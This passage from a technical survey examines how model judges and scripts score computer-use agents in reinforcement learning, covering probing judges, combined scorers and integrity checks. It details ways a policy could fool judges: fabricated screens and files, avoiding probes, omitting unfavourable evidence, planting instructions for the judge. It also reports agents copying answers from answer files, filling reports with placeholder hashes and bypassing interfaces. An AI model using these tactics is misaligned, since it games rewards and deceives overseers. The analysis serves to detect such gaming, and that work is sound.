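|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRe | Dai and colleagues | 100 tasks | 92% | Not reported |
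| ProRe | Cui and colleagues | 361 tasks | 80–81% | 87–88% |
| VAGEN | Cui and colleagues | The same 361 tasks | 83–85% | 93% |
| VeriCUA (4B judge) | Its own researchers | 414 attempts | 82% | Not reported |

The two results for ProRe differ by more than 10 points, so a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the attempts and models in the test. The standard of comparison matters about as much. Cui and colleagues found that the scripts had rejected many valid solutions, so VAGEN's agreement rises by 8–10 points when it is measured against human labels instead. Their annotators also reviewed every attempt that the scripts had passed and found no false positives. Like other error rates on ordinary attempts, this result doesn't show how accurate the scripts would be during training.

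VAGEN's precision and recall against the human labels imply that it passed about 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failed attempts and 5% of UI-TARS's. ZeroGUI's method, which reads screenshots without probing, passed about 25% and 11% of the same two groups with the same judging model. Probing therefore roughly halved the false-positive rate on ordinary attempts. Cai and colleagues don't report how often SmartSnap's judge was wrong.

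### The plateau in prompted judges

The VeriCUA paper also tested whether a larger model makes a better probing judge. It put several untrained models, guided only by a prompt, into the same system and measured their agreement with the benchmarks' scripts.

| Judge | OSWorld (desktop) | MobileWorld (phone) | WebArena-Verified (web) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, prompted | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
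| Kimi-K2.6, prompted | 75.9% | 74.0% | 59.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| VeriCUA, trained from Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |

Prompted judges averaged between 68% and 70%, from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4. Adding worked examples to the prompt changed their averages by at most about one point. Training raised the 4B model's average by 4.5 points, which put it 5.4 points above GPT-5.4 with examples. The researchers conclude that a judge's strategy matters more than its size, because the request alone doesn't show which checks will produce useful evidence.

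The plateau exists only in the average. GPT-5.4 did 8 points better than the prompted 4B model on desktop tasks, but its poor results on phone tasks cancelled out that advantage. Prompted models smaller than 4B also did worse, averaging 62% at 2B and 51% at 1B. On desktop tasks, the trained judge beat GPT-5.4 by about 2 verdicts in 1,656, which suggests that a small trained judge can match a much larger one for desktop training, but not that it is more accurate.

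### What a probe costs

Dai and colleagues estimate that ProRe costs 6.3 cents per attempt, compared with 1.0–1.7 cents for judges that read only the record. At that rate, the 51,200 verdicts in the training run considered earlier would cost about $3,200. The per-attempt figure appears to cover only planning the checks and comparing the claims, not the evaluator agent's own steps.

They argue that better verdicts can repay this cost. They estimate that a developer would need 1,779 attempts with ProRe, or 1,885 with the best alternative, to collect 1,000 successes that the judge recognises. The savings cover the more expensive judge if each attempt costs more than about 78 cents. This calculation counts only the successes that a judge misses, so it leaves out the harm done by rewarding failures.

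VAGEN avoids some of the work by checking the record first. It used about 12 images per verdict on Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts, half as many as ProRe and slightly fewer than ZeroGUI. But it took 17 steps on average, and each step normally requires a call to a large model. The virtual machine also has to keep running during judging, which delays the next attempt.

VeriCUA's probe used 48–60% fewer tokens when the trained judge directed it than when GPT-5.4 did. That comparison excludes the judge's own tokens, although a 4B judge would be much cheaper to run than GPT-5.4. SmartSnap moves most of the work to the agent. By the end of training, its agents submitted about 1.5 pieces of evidence per attempt, and the judge assessed that evidence three times. Cai and colleagues don't convert these figures into a monetary cost.

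### Effects on training

Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 6,000 generated desktop tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Its success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN as the reward, and to 30.5% with ProRe. OSWorld's scripts measured success, so the policy couldn't have improved just by learning to fool VAGEN, but it could still have learned some ways to fool it alongside real skills. Training involved about 96,000 verdicts, or about 1.5 million judging steps if VAGEN took as many steps per verdict as it did in the accuracy test.

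VeriCUA reported a smaller effect. It trained a 4B agent on 206 OSWorld tasks and counted how many of 280 tasks the agent solved at least once in four tries. The count rose from 123 to 132 with VeriCUA's full system, to 128 with the same system but an untrained judge, and to 127 with ZeroGUI's method. These results are close enough that a few lucky attempts could change the ranking. On the 74 multi-application tasks, none of which the agent had trained on, the full system raised the count from 13 to 17.

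SmartSnap's largest reported gain is 26 percentage points, for Qwen3-8B on AndroidLab's 138 phone tasks. About 17 of those points came before reinforcement learning, when the model learned to imitate stronger models that did the tasks and submitted evidence. Reinforcement learning added 9 points for this model and between 0.3 and 7 for three others. A different model judge from the one used in training read each whole attempt and decided whether it succeeded. This makes it somewhat less likely that the judge counted tricks as progress, but the two judges could share weaknesses. The experiment used text descriptions of the phone's screen instead of screenshots, so it doesn't test whether images can mislead a judge.

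### When the judge decides not to look

A probe can protect against a misleading final screen only if the judge runs it. During the agent's training, VeriCUA's judge requested a probe for 4.3% of attempts. It based the other rewards on the list of actions and the latest screenshots, much like a judge that can't probe.

This follows partly from how the researchers trained the judge. A correct verdict earned 1.0 without a probe and 0.7 with one, while a wrong verdict cost 0.7 without a probe and 0.3 with one. If the judge would be right with probability c without probing and q after probing, its expected rewards are

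without a probe: c − 0.7(1 − c) = 1.7c − 0.7

with a probe: 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

Even if a probe always led to the right verdict (q = 1), it would be worthwhile only when c, the judge's confidence that the attempt succeeded, was below 0.82. A judge that is 85% sure should therefore pass the attempt without probing. This saves money on ordinary attempts, but the judge learned how far to trust a screen from attempts by agents that weren't trying to fool it. A policy that learned to leave a convincing screen would also learn to avoid inspection, because the judge skips the probe when its confidence is high.

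VeriCUA's results during the agent's training don't rule out such a problem. The judge agreed with OSWorld's scripts on 81.4% of attempts. Wrong rejections and undecided verdicts can explain at most 5 of the remaining 18.6 percentage points, so at least 13.6% of all attempts passed the judge but failed the scripts. Some of these were probably valid, since Cui and colleagues' annotators accepted 34 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 361 attempts that the scripts had failed. The VeriCUA paper doesn't report a human review to separate the valid attempts from false positives.

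VAGEN can also stop early, and the agent's reasoning could mislead it into doing so. A model shortens that reasoning before the judge reads it, removing the plans but keeping the agent's descriptions of what was on the screen. A false description could make the judge think a probe is unnecessary. VAGEN's average of 17 steps suggests that it seldom stopped so early in tests.

ProRe probes every attempt, so a policy can't avoid inspection by looking successful. A developer could get part of this protection with fewer probes by having the judge also probe a random share of the attempts it would otherwise pass.

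### Fabricated state and missing history

When the judge does probe the machine, it catches tricks that affect only the screen. It catches fabricated state less reliably, as four versions of the expenses task show.

| What the agent did | What a probe would find |
|---|---|
| Typed "Export complete" into a text editor and exported nothing | No PDF on the Desktop |
| Exported a PDF from a blank document that contains only 4,310 | A PDF with no receipts, and an uncorrected workbook |
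| Typed 4,310 over the formula, saved and exported | The right total everywhere, unless the probe clicks on the cell |
| Deleted the receipts by accident and typed in twelve invented amounts that add up to 4,310 | A workbook and a PDF that both look correct |

To catch the typed total, the judge has to check how the cell works as well as what it shows. A probing judge can therefore have the same gap as a weak script, but the gap may vary between attempts because the judge chooses new checks each time. This makes a trick less reliable, but the agent is still rewarded when it works. One of ProRe's sample checks has such a gap. The task is to delete an expense called "Rental Income", and the judge looks for that expense in the app. An agent that deleted every expense would pass the check, although the record of its steps might reveal the other deletions.

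No check of the final state can reliably catch the invented receipts, because the original amounts are gone. The machine may keep traces, such as file dates or a shell history, but an agent with a command line can alter many of them. A probe can therefore supplement a record of the agent's commands, like the one WeaveBench's judge reads, but can't replace it.

Probing also gives the agent new ways to influence the judge. VAGEN runs its commands on the machine the agent has just used, so an agent with enough access could alter the programs those commands call. An agent could also leave a file of instructions for the judge, which the judge might follow when it opens the file. None of the four papers reports testing either attack.

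### Probes that change the evidence

Suppose the agent leaves the corrected workbook open without saving it. When a probe closes the window, a prompt to save the changes appears. If the probe clicks "Save", it completes the agent's task, and any later check will find a correct workbook.

The researchers anticipated such accidents. Dai and colleagues instruct ProRe's evaluator never to present its own actions as the agent's, even if it taps "Save" or "Delete" while investigating. The reasoner discards claims about changes the evaluator caused. These safeguards protect the verdict only if the evaluator notices that it changed something. VeriCUA instructs its probe not to save, delete or edit anything, but also gives it the computer's administrator password.

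When Cui and colleagues had VAGEN judge the same machine several times, they used a prompt and a second model that screened its actions to keep it read-only. Accuracy was only slightly lower without these limits, which suggests that VAGEN rarely damaged important evidence. Copying the whole machine before each probe would be safer, but the team found that saving and restoring copies takes too much time and storage.

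A judge's probes may change the machine it inspects, which also makes the judge harder to train. GRPO compares several attempts from the same starting point, but the judge gets only one attempt at each finished machine, because repeating the agent's actions may not recreate the state that the probe changed. VeriCUA therefore compares rewards across different machines. It also records the script's result before each probe, so that the probe can't affect the label.

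### Evidence chosen by the agent

SmartSnap makes it harder for an agent to cheat by misreporting what happened. The agent submits step numbers and the software supplies the recorded screens, so the agent can't describe a result that never appeared. The judge also has to assume that anything missing from the evidence didn't happen, so the agent can't hide a skipped required step by leaving it out.

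But the same rule helps an agent that did something harmful. In the expenses task, it could submit genuine screens of the corrected formula and the finished PDF, and leave out the later step in which it closed the workbook without saving. A judge with the full record could notice the missing save, but SmartSnap's judge would have to demand proof of saving to catch it. The agent can also stage evidence, since it can take any action before choosing which steps to submit. For example, it could make the PDF from a blank document and submit only the step that opens the PDF.

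Cai and colleagues penalise agents for submitting a lot of evidence, partly to stop them from overwhelming the judge. This removes one way to game the judge but gives agents a reason to leave things out. The fall to 1.5 pieces of evidence per attempt could mean that agents learned to find decisive proof or to omit unfavourable details. Distinguishing the two would require comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels based on the full record.

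The reward also gives agents little reason to admit failure. An agent earns 0.2 for relevant evidence, even if the evidence shows that the task failed, and another 0.8 for a pass. An agent that falsely claims success therefore earns the same 0.2 as one that honestly reports failure if the judge catches it, and the full 1.0 if the judge doesn't. Taking away the 0.2 for false claims would fix this.

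### No test against a policy trained to fool the judge

None of the four projects deliberately trained a policy to fool its judge, and none tested its judge on a set of fabricated final states. ProRe left reinforcement learning to future work, but Cui and colleagues' comparison did train policies against it. Policies were also trained against VAGEN, SmartSnap and VeriCUA, so they could have learned to fool the judges. Only VeriCUA reports comparing the judge's verdicts with a second measure, a set of scripts, throughout training. The trained judge stayed closer to the scripts than the untrained one, by 4.2 points in the first half of training and 3.2 in the second. These results show no sudden collapse, but the scripts can also miss fabricated state.

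A first test wouldn't require any training. It would run each probing judge on the final states that BenchJack's exploits fabricate in OSWorld, once with the record of how the exploit worked and once without it. The results would show how many of the fabricated states each judge detects and how much its detection depends on the record.

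## Scores that combine scripts with model judges

State checkers and VLM judges often miss different failures, as the expenses task shows. Developers can therefore combine them by passing only the attempts that both accept, assigning each part of a task to the scorer better suited to it, or giving the judge the expected answers that a script would normally check against.

### Requiring two scorers to agree

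Suppose a script passes 5% of failed attempts and rejects 30% of successes, while a judge passes 20% of failures and rejects 10% of successes. If their errors are independent, both pass 1% of failures (0.05 × 0.20) and 63% of successes (0.70 × 0.90). Requiring both to pass an attempt therefore removes most wrong passes but rejects 37% of successes, more than either scorer does alone.

The gain is smaller if the two scorers tend to pass the same failures. If their false-positive rates are f₁ and f₂, and ρ is the correlation between their verdicts on failed attempts, the probability that both pass a failure is

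f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂))

The table applies this to 1,000 attempts, 200 of them successes, and assumes the same correlation for successes and failures. In the row for complete overlap, the judge passes every failure that the script passes, and the script rejects every success that the judge rejects.

| Rule | Successes passed (of 200) | Failures passed (of 800) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
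| Script alone | 140 | 40 | 78% |
| Judge alone | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| Both must pass, independent errors | 126 | 8 | 94% |
| Both must pass, correlation of 0.3 | 134 | 29 | 82% |
| Both must pass, complete overlap | 140 | 40 | 78% |
| Either may pass, independent errors | 194 | 192 | 50% |

A correlation of 0.3 more than triples wrong passes, and if the overlap is complete, the judge adds nothing to the script. Accepting a pass from either scorer recovers nearly all the successes, but it lets through more failures than using the judge alone, and a policy has to fool only one of the two.

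Repeated verdicts from one model are a poor substitute for a second scorer. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-120B judge criteria for coding tasks up to nine times each. The model was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the criteria. On these, a single verdict was correct 10.5% of the time, and a majority vote of seven verdicts was correct only 2.4% of the time. Combining different models can work better. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tested this on database queries. Requiring two or three strong models to agree removed much of the incorrect code and kept most of the correct code, but the result depended on which models were combined.

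A script and a model judge should make fewer of the same mistakes than two model judges, because they check different evidence. They can still miss the same failure. If an agent in the expenses task types 4,310 over the broken formula instead of fixing it, a script that reads only the PDF will pass the run, and a judge that sees the right total on the screen may pass it too.

Requiring both scorers to agree also changes which tricks a policy learns. Suppose a fabricated file always passes the script and passes the judge one time in five. With the script alone, the trick passes 100% of the time and real successes pass 70%, so training favours the trick. If both scorers must pass an attempt, and their errors on successes are independent, the trick passes 20% of the time and real successes 63%, so training favours real work. But the average attempt in the table passes only 13% of the time, so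 the trick still gets a small positive advantage. With the judge alone, the trick also passes 20% of the time, but the average is 34%, so its advantage is negative. Adding a script can therefore reinforce a trick that the judge alone would discourage, because it lowers the average pass rate.

A third rule is to leave disputed attempts unscored. *CUARewardBench* tests a version without scripts, which combines verdicts from vision-language models given different prompts. This version scores an attempt only if the verdicts are unanimous, and reaches 89.8% precision and 93.3% negative predictive value. In the example with independent errors, the script and judge would disagree on about a quarter of the attempts. Leaving these out of training would avoid many wrong rewards, but the agent would not be penalized for a trick that fooled only one scorer.

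### Dividing a task between scripts and judges

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the successor to OSWorld, uses scripts wherever a program can check the result and model judges for the rest. It has 108 tasks, which often involve several applications and take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. In one, the agent files a travel reimbursement using receipts, bank records, an earlier report and an email that arrives while it is working.

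Tasks average 27.25 checkpoints each. The scoring program tests all of them against the final state, in no fixed order, so an agent can take a route the task's designer didn't expect. Model judges handle questions such as whether an edited image meets visual requirements or whether an email suits its context. They answer yes-or-no checklist items instead of giving an overall rating. Their verdicts make up 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score for any task.

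This limits what an agent can gain by misleading the judge. If every checkpoint must pass, fooling the judge with a false claim is not enough, because the state must also pass the scripts' checks. With partial credit, the same claim could still earn up to half the points on a few tasks.

The researchers also tested each of the judge's prompts on prepared states with known labels, including wrong states that are easy to confuse with correct ones. They accepted a prompt only if it worked consistently across several judge models. In the expenses task, a suitable wrong state might be a PDF that shows all twelve receipts but the old total. A judge that marks this PDF correct is responding to the document's general appearance, which a test with an empty PDF wouldn't reveal.

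A separate validation used three states from each of 20 tasks, and most of these states came from agents' attempts. Four judge configurations agreed with human labels on 93.0–98.5% of the checkpoints. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge in the main experiments, was the most accurate. Weighted by points, its errors affected 1.4% of the judged score, which would be less than 0.2% of the total score if the other tasks were similar. These error rates are good for a benchmark, but the states didn't come from a policy trained against the judge.

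Most of the remaining risk is therefore in the scripts. The benchmark's developers audited them for ways to earn credit through files, browser storage or programming interfaces without doing the task. They also looked for checks that tested too little. For example, a check that tests only the waypoints of a walking route would also pass a driving route through the same places. In other audits, they looked for valid work that the scripts rejected, often because of harmless differences in formatting.

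The self-hosted websites show why such audits matter. Like CUA-Gym's, they might let an agent write the required result directly into a site's data, because they include a page where task authors can edit that data. The judge's share of the score wouldn't help unless one of its questions was about how the agent produced the result.

### Giving the judge hidden answers

A judge often has to decide whether an answer is right without knowing the correct answer. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) addresses this by giving the judge "privileged information", which means facts from the task's set-up scripts. These scripts put data into the application before the agent starts, so they often determine the correct result.

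In one task, the agent has to add up the minutes a drone operator flew in October 2023. The set-up script created two matching flights, of 45 and 90 minutes, along with others from the wrong month or operator. The judge is told that the answer is 135 minutes, but the agent is not. A coding agent extracts these facts, a model with web search checks claims about outside data, and the final summary is supposed to include only verified facts.

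A model then writes a checklist of five to eight items, with points that add up to 100. If wᵢ is the number of points for item i, and vᵢ is the judge's verdict on it (1 for done and 0 for not done), the score is

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_Nv_N

An integrity check with three or four more items follows. It covers whether the agent used the intended software, reached the result through the software's interface instead of editing files directly, and avoided shortcuts that exist only in the test environment. If the agent fails any item, V becomes 0.

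Giving the judge facts hidden from the agent can expose some fabrication that the final state alone can't. In the expenses task, a judge that knows the original amounts could notice the invented receipts if a screenshot shows their amounts. But if the agent can read these facts, they become another leaked answer file like WebArena's.

Aggarwal and colleagues compared their checklist judge with a judge that gave a single pass or fail and with scripts written by a model. They used 60 random runs by Gemini 3 Flash, which people had also assessed. The checklist judge matched the human assessment on 56 runs (93.3%), the pass-or-fail judge on 49 (81.7%), and the scripts on 26 (43.3%).

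The result for scripts is weak evidence about carefully written ones. The paper attributes it to scripts that couldn't read the applications' data formats, and acknowledges that manually written checks could be much better. That explanation seems incomplete. Gemini 3 Flash passed only 22.6% of the test tasks according to the checklist judge, so scripts that marked every run as a failure should have agreed with people about three-quarters of the time. Unless the sample was unusual, many of the scripts must have marked failed runs as successful.

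It is also hard to tell why the checklist judge did better than the simpler judge. The paper says in one place that the simpler judge saw only the end state, and in another that it received the trajectory. The checklist judge also had hidden facts and assessed separate items, and no experiment isolates the effect of each difference. The 60 runs also did not test agents that were trying to exploit the checklist.

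### What the integrity check caught

The researchers reviewed the integrity flags from about 3,000 runs. Among runs with more than 75 points, the judge flagged 21, and 15 of the flags were correct. Eighteen of the flagged runs had already lost enough points to fail. The other three had perfect scores and were wrongly flagged. An automatic zero for flagged runs would therefore have failed three legitimate runs and no cheating runs that the task checklist had passed.

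The check matters more if a developer trains on partial scores. In one run, the agent investigated two disk images in the forensics program Autopsy, then filled nearly every entry in its report with the same placeholder hash, even though the correct hashes, which identify individual files, were visible on the screen. The run scored 87.5 points before the integrity check reduced its score to zero. Without the check, a policy could have received a high reward for a partly fabricated report.

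Some shortcuts probably went unnoticed, because the review covered only flagged runs. The judge also receives only the first three screenshots, the last three and every third one in between. A shortcut visible in only one screenshot from the middle of a run therefore has a two-in-three chance of being left out. A log of the agent's commands, like the one that exposed WeaveBench's forged screenshots, would be more reliable evidence.

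### Comparing the screen with a finished one

*GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge of a phone agent the last screenshot of a successful run as a reference. A model chooses the elements that matter to the task from a list of those on the screen, and software draws boxes around them. During training, the judge compares this marked screenshot with the agent's current screen and also reads the list of the agent's actions.

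On more than 300 phone runs, this judge averaged 91.5% accuracy across four models, compared with 77.6% for the best earlier method. With Qwen3-VL-32B as the model, accuracy was 92.1%. It fell to 90.5% without the boxes, 86.4% without the action history and 76.8% without the reference picture. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reference picture, which shows the judge what a finished task looks like.

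An earlier judge that relied on the action history rarely rejected successes but passed many failures. A judge given only the marked picture passed fewer failures but still rejected some successes. Using both the history and the picture reduced the imbalance between these two errors, much as a script and a judge can correct each other.

Scripts still worked slightly better as the training reward. Zhang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-7B on 42 AndroidWorld tasks and tested it on the full benchmark. Its success rate rose from 26.7% to 30.2% with their judge as the reward and to 32.8% with scripts. The two results differ by about three tasks out of 116, which is too few to show that either reward is generally better.

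Using a reference picture makes a judge somewhat rigid, like a script. The method stores one successful end state per task, so it may reject a valid result that looks different. It also works poorly when success means something is absent, such as a deleted file, and it can reward the agent on a question-answering task before the agent has answered.

The method also checks for success after every action. If a judge wrongly passed 2% of unfinished screens at random, an agent would have a 26% chance of at least one wrong pass in 15 steps. Errors on similar screens tend to repeat, so the real chance would probably be lower. But a policy could learn to open a screen that resembles the reference picture, even if the file or setting behind it is wrong.

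### Turning a judge's criteria into scripts

*Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach of Scale AI, which sells training data and therefore has a commercial interest in the quality of checkers. Professionals write a rubric for a task. Coding models then write a script for each item that a program can assess reliably, and a model judge scores the rest.

One reason to convert items to scripts is consistency. Scale's judge gave three copies of the same work scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while the scripts gave all three the same score. The scripts also agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the items the judge had passed. But this comparison leaves out the items the judge failed, and agreement doesn't prove that either was right.

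All 603 scripts that Scale generated gave a reference answer full marks, but a test on defective work gave a much worse result. For 38 tasks, the researchers changed the most important number in an otherwise correct document, and none of the 38 checkers failed it. Twenty-five still gave it a perfect score. The other 13 detected the error, but their total scores fell by only 0.4–10.7% because they averaged that item with many others.

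The same thing could happen in the expenses task. If a rubric had 20 equally weighted items, a PDF with the old total of 3,940 could still score 95%. Shi and colleagues recommend hard gates for such facts, so that a wrong total fails the attempt and the other items count only if the total is right. They don't report repeating the corruption test with these gates.

*Anchor* (2026) uses a similar rule for tasks in business-planning software. Let c be the percentage of constraints that a plan satisfies, o a score for how good the plan is, and h a score for documentation and keeping the work isolated. The reward is

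- 0 if the attempt triggers a hard gate
- 0.25c if any constraint fails
- 0.25c + 0.60o + 0.15h otherwise

A plan that satisfies nine of ten constraints earns 22.5 points regardless of its other qualities, so high quality scores can't hide a serious error. But if every other attempt in the group scores zero, standard GRPO reinforces that plan as strongly as it would a perfect one. Giving a zero is safer when getting a fact wrong makes the result worthless.

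A judge can also add detail to a script's result. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), which doesn't concern computer use, adds a learned model's continuous score to rule-based checks because pass-or-fail rewards give too little information for training. On a desktop task, the extra score would be safest if it ranked only the attempts that the script had already passed. If it also ranked failed attempts, it could favour the most convincing false claim, as SeekJudge's graded reward can.

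A gate or a script also can't correct a judge that never receives the evidence. One of Scale's judges graded financial memos from extracted text that left out the charts. It gave credit for charts that weren't in its input, yet scored a perfect memo at only 0.5. After the researchers added a vision model, that memo's score rose to 0.98, and the judge detected a chart that showed a loss as a gain.

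Shi and colleagues also criticise two OSWorld 2.0 tasks. One requires an agent to compile a checklist from ten files but is graded only pass or fail, and the other can give zero for a meeting whose timing or format differs slightly from the expected answer. So a high average number of checkpoints doesn't guarantee partial credit on every task. They also object that a strong model got 0 on the first task while two weaker models got 1, but this alone isn't evidence of a scoring error, since a strong model can make a mistake that a weaker one avoids.

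### When a shortcut is gaming

An agent may get the right result by a route the task's author didn't expect. For an integrity check, someone has to decide whether the route matters, and better evidence can't settle that question.

*OSWORLD 2.0* examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of them. Some called hidden programming interfaces or changed an application's internal data, while others forced programs to close or altered system settings. The benchmark reports this behaviour as a safety concern, separately from the task score, whereas Gym-Anything's integrity check would give many such runs a zero.

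The next table lists four cases that Gym-Anything's judge or Scale's researchers treated as violations. In each, the agent's result was correct or appeared to be.

| What the agent did | Why the method might matter |
|---|---|
| Mistyped a number in a statistics program, but reported the correct probability, which the program had never displayed | The user may need a figure that the program can reproduce |
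| Wrote a working psychology experiment in a terminal after failing to use the editor named in the request | The developer may be training the agent to use that editor |
| Excluded a bot from a study by its ID, although the request asked for criteria based on the data | The code would miss a different bot in new data |
| Copied the text of two financial reports from the file of expected answers | A real user would have no such file |

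Only the last case is clearly gaming, because the shortcut depends entirely on there being a test. The bot case is close to gaming, since the agent left out the analysis the user had asked for. In the psychology case, the agent broke an explicit instruction but wrote a usable experiment, which many users would accept if the agent told them what it had done. The case of the correct probability is harder to classify, because the agent apparently calculated the number some other way but presented it as the program's output.

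A developer could ask whether the shortcut would work on a real user's computer, and whether the user would still accept the result after learning how the agent produced it. In the expenses task, an agent that corrected the formula and exported the PDF with two commands instead of twenty clicks would pass both tests, while one that read 4,310 from a set-up file and typed it into a blank document would fail both.

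The answer can also depend on the purpose of the training. A developer who wants an agent to learn a graphical interface has good reason not to reward terminal commands, even when a user would prefer them. Removing the terminal from the virtual machine would prevent these commands more reliably than asking a judge to notice each one. If the terminal has to stay, the developer should specify in the request what the agent may use it for. Otherwise, the integrity check enforces a rule the agent couldn't have known.

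Giving a zero for every departure from the expected route would again reject valid but unexpected work, a problem that judges were meant to solve. Rosset and colleagues keep separate process and outcome scores partly because an agent can succeed by an unexpected but valid path. Shi and colleagues recommend assessing whether a rubric can be gamed separately from whether an agent cheated, and requiring evidence from the run, such as a command that opened the answer file, before calling it cheating. With separate records, a developer can give zero for a copied answer, a smaller penalty for not using the editor the task named, and full credit for a faster way to export a PDF.
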